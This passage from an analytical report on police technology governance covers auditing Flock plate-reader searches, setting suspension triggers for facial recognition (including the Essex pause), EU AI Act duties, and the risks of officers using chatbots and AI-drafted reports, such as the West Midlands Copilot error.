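Many entries in these logs would have been useless even to a supervisor who read them. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la", and nobody noticed. A campaign group in Joplin, Missouri, found that officers had given a one-word reason for 85 per cent of searches and linked fewer than 3 per cent to a criminal case.

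A fixed list of reasons prevents nonsense entries and lets an auditor count searches by type. Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a list in December 2025. But ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) argues that a list just shows officers which answers are acceptable, whether or not they are true. With free text, officers may type what they are actually doing, which is how the immigration searches came to light.

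A force can use both, so that the officer picks the offence from a list, enters the case number and adds a few words on why this vehicle matters to the case. Officers can still lie in any of these fields. A Wisconsin officer charged with misconduct had labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, which would pass as an offence type or as free text. If he had needed to enter a case number, he would have had to invent a case or use a real one, and an auditor could have caught either.

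### What Flock and the police changed

In July 2025, Flock began giving agencies the option to require a case number. In April 2026, it introduced Audit Assistance, which flags searches that differ from an agency's usual pattern, such as repeated searches for one plate. The company described earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive" in Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026).

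Croft reports that Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees after the tool flagged possible misuse. Savannah's mayor said the safeguards had worked. But as the ACLU points out, nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret to stop officers from evading them, and no independent evaluator has tested it. Comparing searches with an agency's usual pattern could also fail in agencies where misuse is common. A fired officer in Niceville, Florida, claimed that nearly everyone in his department used the system improperly, although the chief said an audit had found only him.

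About a week after the Post's investigation, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Audit Assistance and case codes would become mandatory for all police customers by the end of 2026. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator must then review the search. Langley also promised that Flock would automatically suspend users whose searches look abnormal, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the same day that Flock was still considering this. Flock also cut the default retention period for plate readings from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods.

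Some police forces went further. Milwaukee took access away from most of its officers, and Lufkin, Texas, disabled all its Flock cameras after an officer was indicted on 100 counts. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of more than 50 agencies or local governments that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras that year.

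According to an officer's reply to a records request, quoted by Have I Been Flocked, the logs of searches by other agencies have omitted officers' names and the plates they searched for since 11 December 2025. The change was meant to protect officers and investigations, but it makes outside scrutiny harder because a town can no longer tell from its log whether an officer from another agency has repeatedly looked up the same car.

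### How many searches to check

No force can examine every search by hand. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that users searched San Jose's plate database about 15,000 times a day in the second half of 2025. An auditor can instead check a random sample. If a share *p* of all searches is improper, a sample of *n* contains at least one improper search with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent are improper, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

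The size of the force hardly affects these figures, so auditing 300 searches is about as informative in San Jose as in a much smaller city. The audit takes 25 hours at five minutes per search. Finding nothing wrong in 300 searches suggests that fewer than 1 per cent are improper, but in San Jose that could still mean more than 100 improper searches a day.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search she reviews. She usually can't if the only reason given for a search is "investigation". The table shows the results when 1 per cent of searches are improper and the auditor recognises only some of them.

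| Improper searches the auditor recognises | Chance of finding one in 100 | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 95% | About 300 |
| Half | 39% | 78% | About 600 |
| One in five | 18% | 45% | About 1,500 |
| None | 0% | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Requiring a case number can therefore be more useful than auditing five times as many searches, because the auditor can then check whether the case exists, whether the vehicle appears in it and whether the officer was working on it.

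Random samples are good for estimating how common misuse is, but poor for finding a particular offender. Any one of the Braselton chief's searches might have looked ordinary, but sorting the log by officer and plate would have grouped hundreds of searches for the same two cars. Sorting misses people who misuse the system only once or twice, such as an investigator in Hall County, Georgia, whom the sheriff's office fired over at least two improper searches. A force needs both methods, and neither requires AI.

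### Who should do the auditing

Line supervisors are better suited to frequent, routine checks than to being the only check on searches. They can judge a search fastest because they know which cases their officers are working on, but they are also the officers' colleagues and may be misusing the system themselves. In some towns, the police chief is also the Flock administrator who receives the warnings. The chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned after allegedly using the cameras to watch his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her.

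A professional standards unit, which investigates misconduct within a force, can compare officers across teams and order them to explain themselves. But it serves the same chief as the officers it investigates, and its own staff also need auditing. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, after a separate inquiry found that the detective had also misused it.

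Outside auditors have less reason to protect anyone. The reporters who found suspicious patterns in Florida had no access to case files, so they could spot an officer who searched for one plate hundreds of times but could not tell whether a particular search was justified. An official auditor with a legal right to see the files could do both. Thirteen American states require police to audit their plate searches, according to the Policing Project, but an internal audit may be enough.

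British forces have guidance on this from AIPAS, a research project on AI accountability in policing and security. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) accepts that complete independence inside a force is almost impossible. It recommends that reviewers, wherever practicable, be outside the line management of the people who buy and use the system, and declare personal and financial conflicts of interest. It also recommends that oversight bodies be able to obtain information without going to court, partly through terms in contracts and data sharing agreements. Records about an AI system should meet standards similar to those for evidence in an investigation, including integrity and continuity. The guidance is voluntary, so an outside auditor would still need legal powers if a chief were reluctant to cooperate.

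A sensible way to divide the auditing is for supervisors to check a few searches each week, the professional standards unit to look for patterns across the whole log, and an outside body to take its own random sample once or twice a year. The outside body should also audit searches by the chief and the professional standards staff, because nobody inside the force can easily question them.

### The burden on officers and the danger of the log itself

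If logging a case number takes ten seconds, doing so for San Jose's 15,000 daily searches would take about 42 hours a day in total. Even a short delay could matter in a kidnapping. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned in the Post's investigation that rules which significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether".

Much of this delay is avoidable. Software can fill in the case number when an officer starts a search from an open file, and an officer in an emergency can search first and explain afterwards. The remaining seconds are justified for a tool that can show where someone has been for the past month. A force might still drop the typed reason when officers check a single plate against a list of stolen cars, because such a check reveals little about anyone's movements.

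The log is also sensitive. It can show whom detectives suspect and where a stalking victim parks, and a criminal who obtained it could learn that police were looking for his car. Forces should therefore limit who can read the log and record each time someone does.

A force that publishes its search log could replace each plate with a code that stays the same throughout, so that reporters could see repeated searches without learning whose car it was. The codes would need a secret key, because otherwise anyone could generate the codes for all possible plates and match them to those in the log. But coding the plates this way would also have stopped Bakely from looking up her own car. People could instead ask an outside auditor to look up their cars, and the auditor would withhold an answer only while a genuine investigation is open. A victim would then not have to ask the force that employs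 the person she fears.

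## Monitoring a tool's performance and stopping it

Someone has to keep measuring the tool's performance and have the authority to stop the tool if the results get worse. Performance can fall because the supplier updates the software, the cameras move or criminals change their habits. An audit log can show that every officer had a proper reason to search without revealing that the tool has started picking out the wrong people.

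### The College of Policing's monitoring loop

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises British forces to appoint a product manager for a tool they decide to keep. This person looks for falling performance and checks that earlier fixes still work. The College's advice amounts to a loop:

1. The force sets limits for the tool, such as a maximum number of false alerts.
2. If the tool breaches a limit, a person reviews what happened, the force has the tool retested and retrained, and the matter returns to the ethics committee.
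3. If the tool stays within its limits, the force still retests it at regular intervals, and more often if the risks are high.
4. The force watches for supplier upgrades that could affect performance or compliance with the law.
5. Complaints from staff and the public reach someone who can act on them.
6. The force has a contingency plan, and knows how switching the tool off would affect its other systems.

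The College suggests no figures for the limits and does not say who may suspend the tool, so each force has to decide both in advance. Complaints can correct the force's own counts. If an officer stops the wrong woman, accepts her explanation and forgets to record a false alert, she may be the only person who can report it.

The product manager also needs to monitor how people use the tool. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some users of retrospective facial recognition had uploaded blurred photographs or ones showing several faces, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. Testing the software on good photographs would not reveal this.

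A tool can also be accurate but achieve very little. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a facial recognition trial in which London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The cameras produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. Because the false alert rate was very low, only a rule requiring a minimum benefit, such as a set number of wanted people found, would have prompted anyone to stop using the tool.

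### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift means that the data a tool receives in use differs from the data the force tested it on. Suppose a force tests its live cameras in July and then uses them on dark December afternoons, when people wear hoods and scarves. The software is the same, but it will probably miss more wanted people.

Facial recognition rates can vary even in good weather. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran one algorithm on footage from five sunny days in London and Cardiff. The algorithm recognised 84 per cent of the volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. Different volunteers took part on different days, which may explain some of the gap.

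Concept drift means that the data look the same but no longer predict the same thing. For example, a risk model might learn that car thefts follow house burglaries, because thieves break in to take the keys. If thieves start using electronic devices to unlock cars from the street, burglary reports will look the same but will be much less useful for predicting where the next car will be stolen.

The product manager can detect data drift from the inputs alone, for example by tracking the average resolution of the images. To detect concept drift, she has to compare predictions with what happened later, and police action can distort that comparison. If patrols prevent thefts on the streets with the highest scores, good predictions will look wrong. She would get a fairer comparison if a random sample of streets kept their usual patrols, whatever their scores.

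Missed faces are hard to count because they raise no alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) explains that a force can measure misses only by putting known people, such as its own officers, on a special watchlist and counting how often the system recognises them. Repeating this test each season would show whether winter conditions affect how many faces the system misses.

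### A trigger for suspension

The College suggests that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most scenarios. The force's senior responsible owner, who answers for its use of the technology, decides what level is acceptable. If 10,000 people pass the camera, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10 false alerts on average. The actual number will vary by chance, so a force that stopped the system at 11 would often stop it when the underlying rate had not changed.

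If false alerts occur independently, and the force expects λ of them, the probability of *k* or more is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The table applies this formula with 10 expected false alerts, and then with 20, to show what happens if the true rate has doubled.

| False alerts in one deployment | Chance if nothing has changed | Chance if the rate has doubled |
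|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 8% | 90% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |
| 25 or more | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

Twenty or more false alerts would occur by chance in only 3 or 4 of every 1,000 deployments, so 20 is a defensible point for suspension. But in a single deployment, that limit would miss a doubling of the false alert rate nearly half the time, so a force could review the tool at 15 and suspend it at 20. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 203 Metropolitan Police deployments in the year to September 2025. At that rate, these limits would cause about 17 unnecessary reviews a year and fewer than one unnecessary suspension.

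One watchlist photograph of a very ordinary face can cause several false alerts, so false alerts are not always independent. Removing the photograph might then fix the problem, but it is still sensible to stop using the tool while someone finds out the cause.

The count also has to include all of the tool's errors. The College of Policing's *Terminology* includes both the alerts that an operator rejects on screen and the mistakes that officers discover after approaching someone. A force that counted only the mistakes discovered after approaching someone would make its software look more accurate than it is.

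### Why small numbers hide differences between ethnic groups

The total can stay within the limit even when one group suffers more than its share of the errors. Suppose a fifth of passers-by are Black, and the system is twice as likely to flag a Black person wrongly as anyone else. Black people would then account for a third of false alerts on average, rather than a fifth. In a deployment with 10 false alerts, about three or four would involve Black people instead of two, and a standard statistical test would detect the bias only about one time in five. If the force pooled ten such deployments, for a total of 100 false alerts, the test would detect it about nine times in ten.

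A difference may be "not statistically significant" only because there were too few errors to tell whether it was real. At a match threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory found seven false alerts, involving three people, and no significant difference between ethnic groups. At 40, the same algorithm on the same footage wrongly flagged Black volunteers on 6.98 per cent of their walks past the cameras and white volunteers on 0.30 per cent. The higher threshold protects people by preventing most false alerts for everyone, but the result at 55 does not prove that the remaining ones fall evenly across ethnic groups.

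Even the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts from a whole year are a small sample. Eight of them concerned Black people, but the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. If half of them were Black, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would concern Black people by chance about once in 18 times. If a fifth were Black, this would happen about once in 13,000 times. As in the Bridges case, outsiders cannot judge the figures without knowing the ethnic mix of the crowds.

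Pooling results from several deployments works best when they used the same software version, threshold and type of watchlist. An analyst should compare the groups within each deployment before combining the results, or a difference between places could be mistaken for a difference between groups. For very accurate systems, pooling one force's deployments would take too long, so it would be better to combine results from several forces or test volunteers at a lower threshold.

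### How Essex Police paused its cameras

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the force had recorded one false alert in 1.7 million faces after more than 50 deployments. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) traces that alert to a thumbnail photograph on the watchlist in October 2024, after which the supplier reconfigured the software to reject such images.

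Three more false alerts followed within nine days in August 2025. The first came from an image of 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have refused, so the earlier fix had failed. The second had a similarity score of 55.19, barely above the threshold of 55. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46. The force paused its deployments on 26 August, the day of the third alert.

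The force also paused its use of the cameras because of a study it had commissioned, in which University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes the pause to this study, while Jennings cites both the study and the false alerts.

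Someone inside the force ordered the stop, but these documents do not name the person. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the pause came before the ICO's audit. The public learned of the pause only when the ICO published the audit in March 2026, almost seven months later. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the ICO told the force to reduce the risks before it resumed.

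The national benchmark of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces would not have triggered this pause. Essex scanned about 34,000 faces in an average deployment, so the benchmark would have allowed 34 false alerts each time. Three in nine days was still alarming compared with the force's own record. If the cameras scanned 150,000 faces in that period, the earlier rate would produce three or more false alerts about once in 9,000 such periods. This estimate is very rough because the earlier rate rests on a single error, but even if the true rate were four times higher, it would happen only about once in 180 periods. A force should therefore base its trigger on its own system's normal performance, with the national figure as an upper limit.

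Several steps preceded the restart:

- The supplier raised the minimum size of faces on the watchlist and on camera, and said it had reduced the difference in recognition between groups.
- The National Physical Laboratory reported no significant ethnic difference at the threshold of 55.
- The police chief scientific adviser advised against a threshold above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need.
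- The ethics committee, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), advised the force to take account of both studies and plan regular tests.
- The senior responsible owner approved an updated legal mandate, which Essex Police (2026) dates to 8 March.

The force kept the threshold at 55, promised quarterly reviews by age, gender and ethnicity, and resumed deployments in April 2026.

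This is close to the loop that the College recommends, and the force deserves credit for stopping without an order. But the evidence for restarting was weaker than it appears from the list. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, before the supplier made its changes, so the laboratory did not test the altered software. The new size limits also may not prevent another false alert like the third, which came from a large image. That alert scored far above 61, and no false alert in the laboratory, where the watchlist photographs faced the camera, scored higher than 61.

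Results since the restart do not settle the matter either. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's figures of 22 deployments and 353,000 faces without a false match. Even if nothing had improved, the force would have had a 58 per cent chance of seeing no false matches, based on its overall false-match rate before the pause. The figures also do not show whether the cameras still recognise Black people more often than others.

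The force's published figures also need checking. Essex Police's website divides its four false alerts by "more than 108,000" faces, while Jennings puts the number of faces at 2,586,230, which makes the error rate 24 times lower. The larger number is more plausible because one deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces. The website also lists a later deployment with an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert, without explaining how this happened.

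Jennings, a detective superintendent, wrote the equality assessment, led the project and served as authorising officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but someone else should judge whether a tool is ready to return. The assessment includes plans for an outside academic review, on a date still to be agreed.

### Suspension and reporting under the AI Act

Essex chose to stop, but EU police forces will be legally required to do so in some circumstances. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a police force using a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the force has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national AI product regulator without undue delay.

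The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify, but a false alert that an operator rejects at once probably would not.

Under Article 73, the provider must then report to the regulator as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 73 applies to the police instead if they cannot reach the provider.

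Police do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, meaning information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force could report that its software matched the wrong man at a certain threshold without naming the real suspect. The exception covers only data, so the duty to suspend still applies. But the force makes the first judgement about what is sensitive, and if it withholds the image and the score, the provider may be unable to find the fault. The postponement of the high-risk rules also applies to these duties.

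### Who can stop a tool, and who can restart it

The College leaves each force to write its own command structure. A sensible division of powers would be:

| Who stops it | What stops | Typical reason | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One camera or search | The picture is poor or the results look wrong | Commander or supervisor |
| Commander on the ground | The deployment | False alerts reach the trigger | Authorising officer |
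| Product manager | All use in the force | A retest fails, or an untested upgrade appears | Senior responsible owner |
| Chief constable | The tool and its contract | Nobody can fix the fault, or the tool achieves too little | The chief, after a new adoption process |
| Regulator or court | Use by the force, within its legal powers | The use is unlawful | The regulator or court |

Stopping a tool should require less authority than restarting it. An operator who has to phone a superintendent before stopping the tool will probably let a few more false alerts through first. The person who approves the restart has time to read the evidence, and should not be the person under pressure to resume using the tool.

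Stopping a tool unnecessarily can also lead to missed arrests. Essex made about 120 arrests with its cameras in a year, so a seven-month pause may have prevented roughly 70, although officers could have found some of those people in other ways. This is a good reason to agree in advance what evidence would be enough to restart the tool.

Some tools are dangerous to switch off without a replacement. If a force suspends software that ranks domestic abuse cases by risk, officers still have to decide whom to visit that night. As a contingency plan, the force might bring back a paper questionnaire and add staff to assess the answers. It should rehearse this plan, because officers who have relied on the software for years may have forgotten how to use the questionnaire.

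### Changes that need fresh approval

A tool can change so much that its original approval no longer describes it. Forces need a rule for this, because a supplier may call something a routine upgrade when it replaces the algorithm. The amount of scrutiny should depend on what has changed:

- **A new purpose, a new source of data or a link to another tool** should go back to whoever approved adoption, with a new legal assessment. Searching passport photographs with software approved for custody photographs is one example.
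- **A new algorithm, a lower threshold or a much larger watchlist** should require a retest and the approval of the senior responsible owner. High-risk tools should also return to the ethics committee.
- **A security patch or a new screen layout** needs only the product manager's approval, after a quick check that the results have not changed.

The National Physical Laboratory's results show that watchlist size can affect whether a system is fair. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory considered the Essex algorithm equitable with a watchlist of 1,800 faces but not with one of 18,000. With the longer list, it expected the system to wrongly flag about 1 in 375 Black women, which is worse than the national benchmark. A superintendent could therefore make a fair system unfair by approving the longer list for a single day, even if the software stayed the same.

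For the quick check, the force can keep a fixed set of photographs with known answers and run the tool on them before and after every upgrade. If the scores shift, the old threshold may no longer work the same way. Fixes need the same check. For example, Essex's cameras now need a face to be 60 pixels in size, up from 50. This should improve the comparison but might miss people who never come close enough.

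### Taking a tool out of use

Sometimes the right decision is to withdraw the tool permanently. Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026) reports that police in Thackerville, Oklahoma, ended their contract for Flock's plate readers and stopped using the cameras. Ending a contract does not by itself remove the cameras from the roadside or delete the data the supplier holds.

The product manager should close every account, disconnect the cameras and databases, and get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted its copies. Before the supplier does so, the force has to retrieve the logs and any records that defendants may need. It also has to remove old outputs from the systems that officers still use, because an abandoned risk score can otherwise stay on a person's file and influence the next officer who opens it.

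If the force withdrew the tool because of a fault, it also needs to find the people the fault may already have harmed. For a face search tool, it could audit past arrests, as Detroit agreed to do, and tell both prosecutors and the defence what it finds.

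## Chatbots and AI-drafted police documents

A police force can withdraw a tool only if it knows officers are using it. It often does not know when officers use chatbots, because they can start without asking anyone. Most chatbots run on a large language model, software that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The text usually reads well whether or not it is true.

### How text tools get past the approval chain

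Formal approval usually starts with a purchase, but a chatbot may not need one. All Kent Police staff have a basic version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, because it comes with the standard office software licence that covers most of the force's users. An officer can also open a free chatbot on her own phone, where the force's IT department cannot see what she types. In either case, there may be no project lead to carry out an impact assessment or approach an ethics committee.

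A chatbot's purpose can also change from one request to the next. Face search software only searches for faces, but an assistant that a force approved for tidying up emails will also assess how dangerous a suspect is if an officer asks it to. The force may have properly assessed the first use without ever considering the second.

The effect on privacy depends on which chatbot the officer uses. According to Kent's procedure, text typed into the force's Copilot stays within its secure systems. But a witness's name typed into a free chatbot on a personal phone goes to an outside company.

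### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, for a match on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam a year earlier. The force also said in its written report to the group that Maccabi's last UK match had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place.

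The force took weeks to explain the mistake. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the claim came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January he said that his force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee that the source was Copilot. The MPs concluded that nobody had told him this before the January hearing and that he had not intentionally misled them, but they criticised him for not finding out. They also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

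*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, shows that the invented match appeared in a report for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the group had decided on the ban, so it did not cause that decision. But the group's chair intended that meeting to consider the question afresh. The committee also found that a letter the force sent on 10 October, before the decision, contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, although Cooke says that the commanders would have had them in mind. AI may therefore have had some influence on the ban, and it did add false material to the case for keeping it.

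People also made mistakes without AI. The report said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch police told the inspectors the number was 1,200. Guildford called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke found that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, with the force too readily accepting information that supported its view of the fans. A ban on chatbots, if officers had obeyed it, would have kept the West Ham match and some of the false claims about Amsterdam out of the report, but not errors like the 5,000 figure.

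Several people had a chance to catch the false match. A commander prepared the report, the most senior level of the force approved it, and the advisory group received it. The force had an intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report did not go through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Requiring a source for every factual claim would probably have exposed the error, because nobody could have found a record of the match.

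In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, who had retired, and of three officers and a staff member over the ban. The investigation does not mean that any of them committed misconduct. Police Professional's *IOPC confirms it will begin independent investigation into Maccabi fans ban* reports that the inquiry includes a referral from the force about the use of AI by one senior officer and one staff member.

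### Two inquiries in Derbyshire

News emerged on 22 October 2026 that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), the officer allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. The IOPC has made no finding.

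The force had approved the tool involved in this alleged misuse, unlike in the West Midlands. From May 2025, Derbyshire allowed officers to use Copilot for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, provided they did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. Investigators are examining the detective's use from then until June 2026. If the allegations are true, the condition did not stop the officer, and the force may have taken up to a year to notice.

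A senior investigator's decision log is meant to show what she decided and why, and defence lawyers can search it for flaws. A chatbot can write convincing reasons for almost any decision, including one the officer has already made for a bad reason. If a chatbot writes the log, the court sees a plausible justification but may learn little about the officer's actual reasons.

IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported on 15 June that Derbyshire Constabulary had removed an officer from frontline duties over the alleged use of AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force was already conducting a criminal inquiry when it referred the officer, a detective, to the IOPC. The allegations could amount to perverting the course of justice. By August, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*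 (2026), several rape convictions were under review, but nobody had been charged. The detective had allegedly told a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways intended to influence charging decisions.

The two inquiries probably concern different officers. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* says so directly, but it is an unsourced summary and so weak evidence. The dates and allegations are consistent with its claim. The criminal inquiry was public eight days before the force referred the detective to the IOPC on 23 June, and it concerns evidence rather than an investigator's own decisions. The referral followed an internal review of the detective's AI use. The criminal inquiry may have prompted that review, but no published account establishes the link.

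### How an AI error can affect a criminal case

Evidence needs provenance, meaning that someone can show where it came from and why it is reliable. Suppose a detective asks a chatbot to summarise eight witness statements, and the summary leaves out the only one that puts the suspect in another town. A prosecutor who relies on the summary may charge him. The defence might find the statement before the trial, but by then he could have spent months in custody.

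Kent Police tries to prevent this by separating evidence from analysis. Its officers may not use Copilot to create or improve witness statements or case file forms. They may use it to build a timeline from statements or to look for lines of enquiry, as long as they check the results and keep any relevant material for disclosure. The force says these uses do not affect the evidential chain.

Using AI to analyze case documents is less dangerous than using it to draft a statement, because people can still check the original documents. But the analysis can influence which evidence the police collect. If an AI-generated timeline leaves out a witness, the detective may never interview the people who could confirm that witness's account, and their evidence will never reach the file.

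Kent's procedure also allows staff to use Copilot to collate material for briefings. The West Midlands report was this kind of document, so Kent might have permitted a similar use of Copilot. The main protection would then have been the duty to check the result for accuracy.

Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the August article in Police Professional, lists questions that a defence lawyer may ask about AI-generated material, including what information the officer gave the system, what it produced, and whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence. Asking the chatbot how it reached its answer does not settle these questions, because it may generate a plausible explanation. The officer needs a saved copy of the exchange. In Kent, users can view past Copilot chats in the application for 60 days, but many trials take place much later, so it is safest to save the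 exchange in the case file on the same day.

Chatbots may also change what witnesses remember. Police Professional's *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* describes research in which people who interacted with AI recalled events less accurately. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether errors build up as information passes through several AI systems. Until there is better evidence, witnesses should give their own account before any software questions them or summarises it.

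In June 2026 Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, said that several forces had been told to stop using AI to draft court statements. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. PoliceAI is also developing software to prepare and check case files, with pilots starting in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. This work is consistent with the instruction to those forces if the new tools keep the records that ordinary chatbots lack, but the pilots will need to test the record-keeping as well as the time saved.

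### From body camera to draft report

Some American police departments use software made specifically for writing reports. The best known is Draft One, which the body camera manufacturer Axon launched in 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. The officer's camera records the incident, and software transcribes the audio.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a draft written as the officer's own account. It does not use the pictures, so it can miss anything that nobody mentioned aloud.
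3. The draft contains blanks for details that the officer must add or delete, such as a description of a person's injuries.
4. The officer corrects the draft and certifies that she has reviewed it.
5. She submits the report, with a notice that AI helped to write it if the department or the law requires one.
6. A supervisor reviews it in the same way as any other report.

Each control catches a different kind of mistake. The officer must fill in the blanks before she can finish, but she can do so without reading the sentences between them. The certificate makes her responsible for those sentences, although she may sign it without thinking. The notice prompts a prosecutor or defence lawyer to look more closely. The supervisor can catch an internal contradiction, but she was usually not at the scene, so she would have to watch the recording to catch a plausible falsehood.

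Departments can also switch on a feature that puts obviously wrong sentences into drafts to test whether officers are reading them. As with the false faces used to test face search operators, catching easy errors does not prove that officers would notice subtler ones. A well-known error from Utah was also easy to spot. According to TechSpot, an AI-generated report said an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background. A person caught this before the report was submitted, but someone is much less likely to notice that the software has attributed one man's threat to his brother.

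### The first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised Draft One in July 2025 because it did not keep the original draft after the officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that the company designed it this way to avoid creating more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

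Axon's position has some merit. When an officer types her own report, nobody keeps her half-finished sentences, and the body camera recording is better evidence of what happened than any draft. A defence lawyer could also use a harmless difference between the draft and the report to make an honest officer look unreliable.

Only the first draft can show whether the software or the officer wrote a particular sentence. Suppose the final report says that a man reached for his waistband before an officer hit him, and the recording does not settle whether he did. If the sentence is in the first draft, the software may have invented it and the officer may have failed to remove it. If it isn't, the officer added it, perhaps from honest memory or to justify the blow. Without the draft, an officer caught in a lie can blame the software, and one who overlooked a software error may be suspected of lying.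 Storing a few pages of text costs almost nothing, so the EFF's argument for keeping drafts is the stronger one.

### What California and Utah require

Two American states have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's SB 180, which took effect in May 2025, requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any report written wholly or partly by AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy.

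Under California's SB 524, which has applied since January 2026, a police report written fully or partly by AI must disclose that fact and name each AI program the officer used. The officer must sign the report to verify that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies the user and any recordings the software used.

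| What a court may want to know | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to write the report? | Yes, from the statement on the report | Yes, from the disclaimer |
| Which program did the officer use? | Yes | Only if the agency chooses to record it |
| Who used it, and with which recordings? | Yes, from the audit trail | Only if the agency chooses to record it |
| What did the software write first? | Yes, from the saved draft | Only if the agency chooses to keep it |
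| Did the officer take responsibility for the content? | Yes, by signature | Yes, by certification |
| When did the officer make each change? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

In the waistband example, a California court could compare the draft with the report to see whether the AI or the officer wrote the sentence. A Utah court would know that AI was used and that the officer had vouched for the report, but might not be able to tell where the sentence came from.

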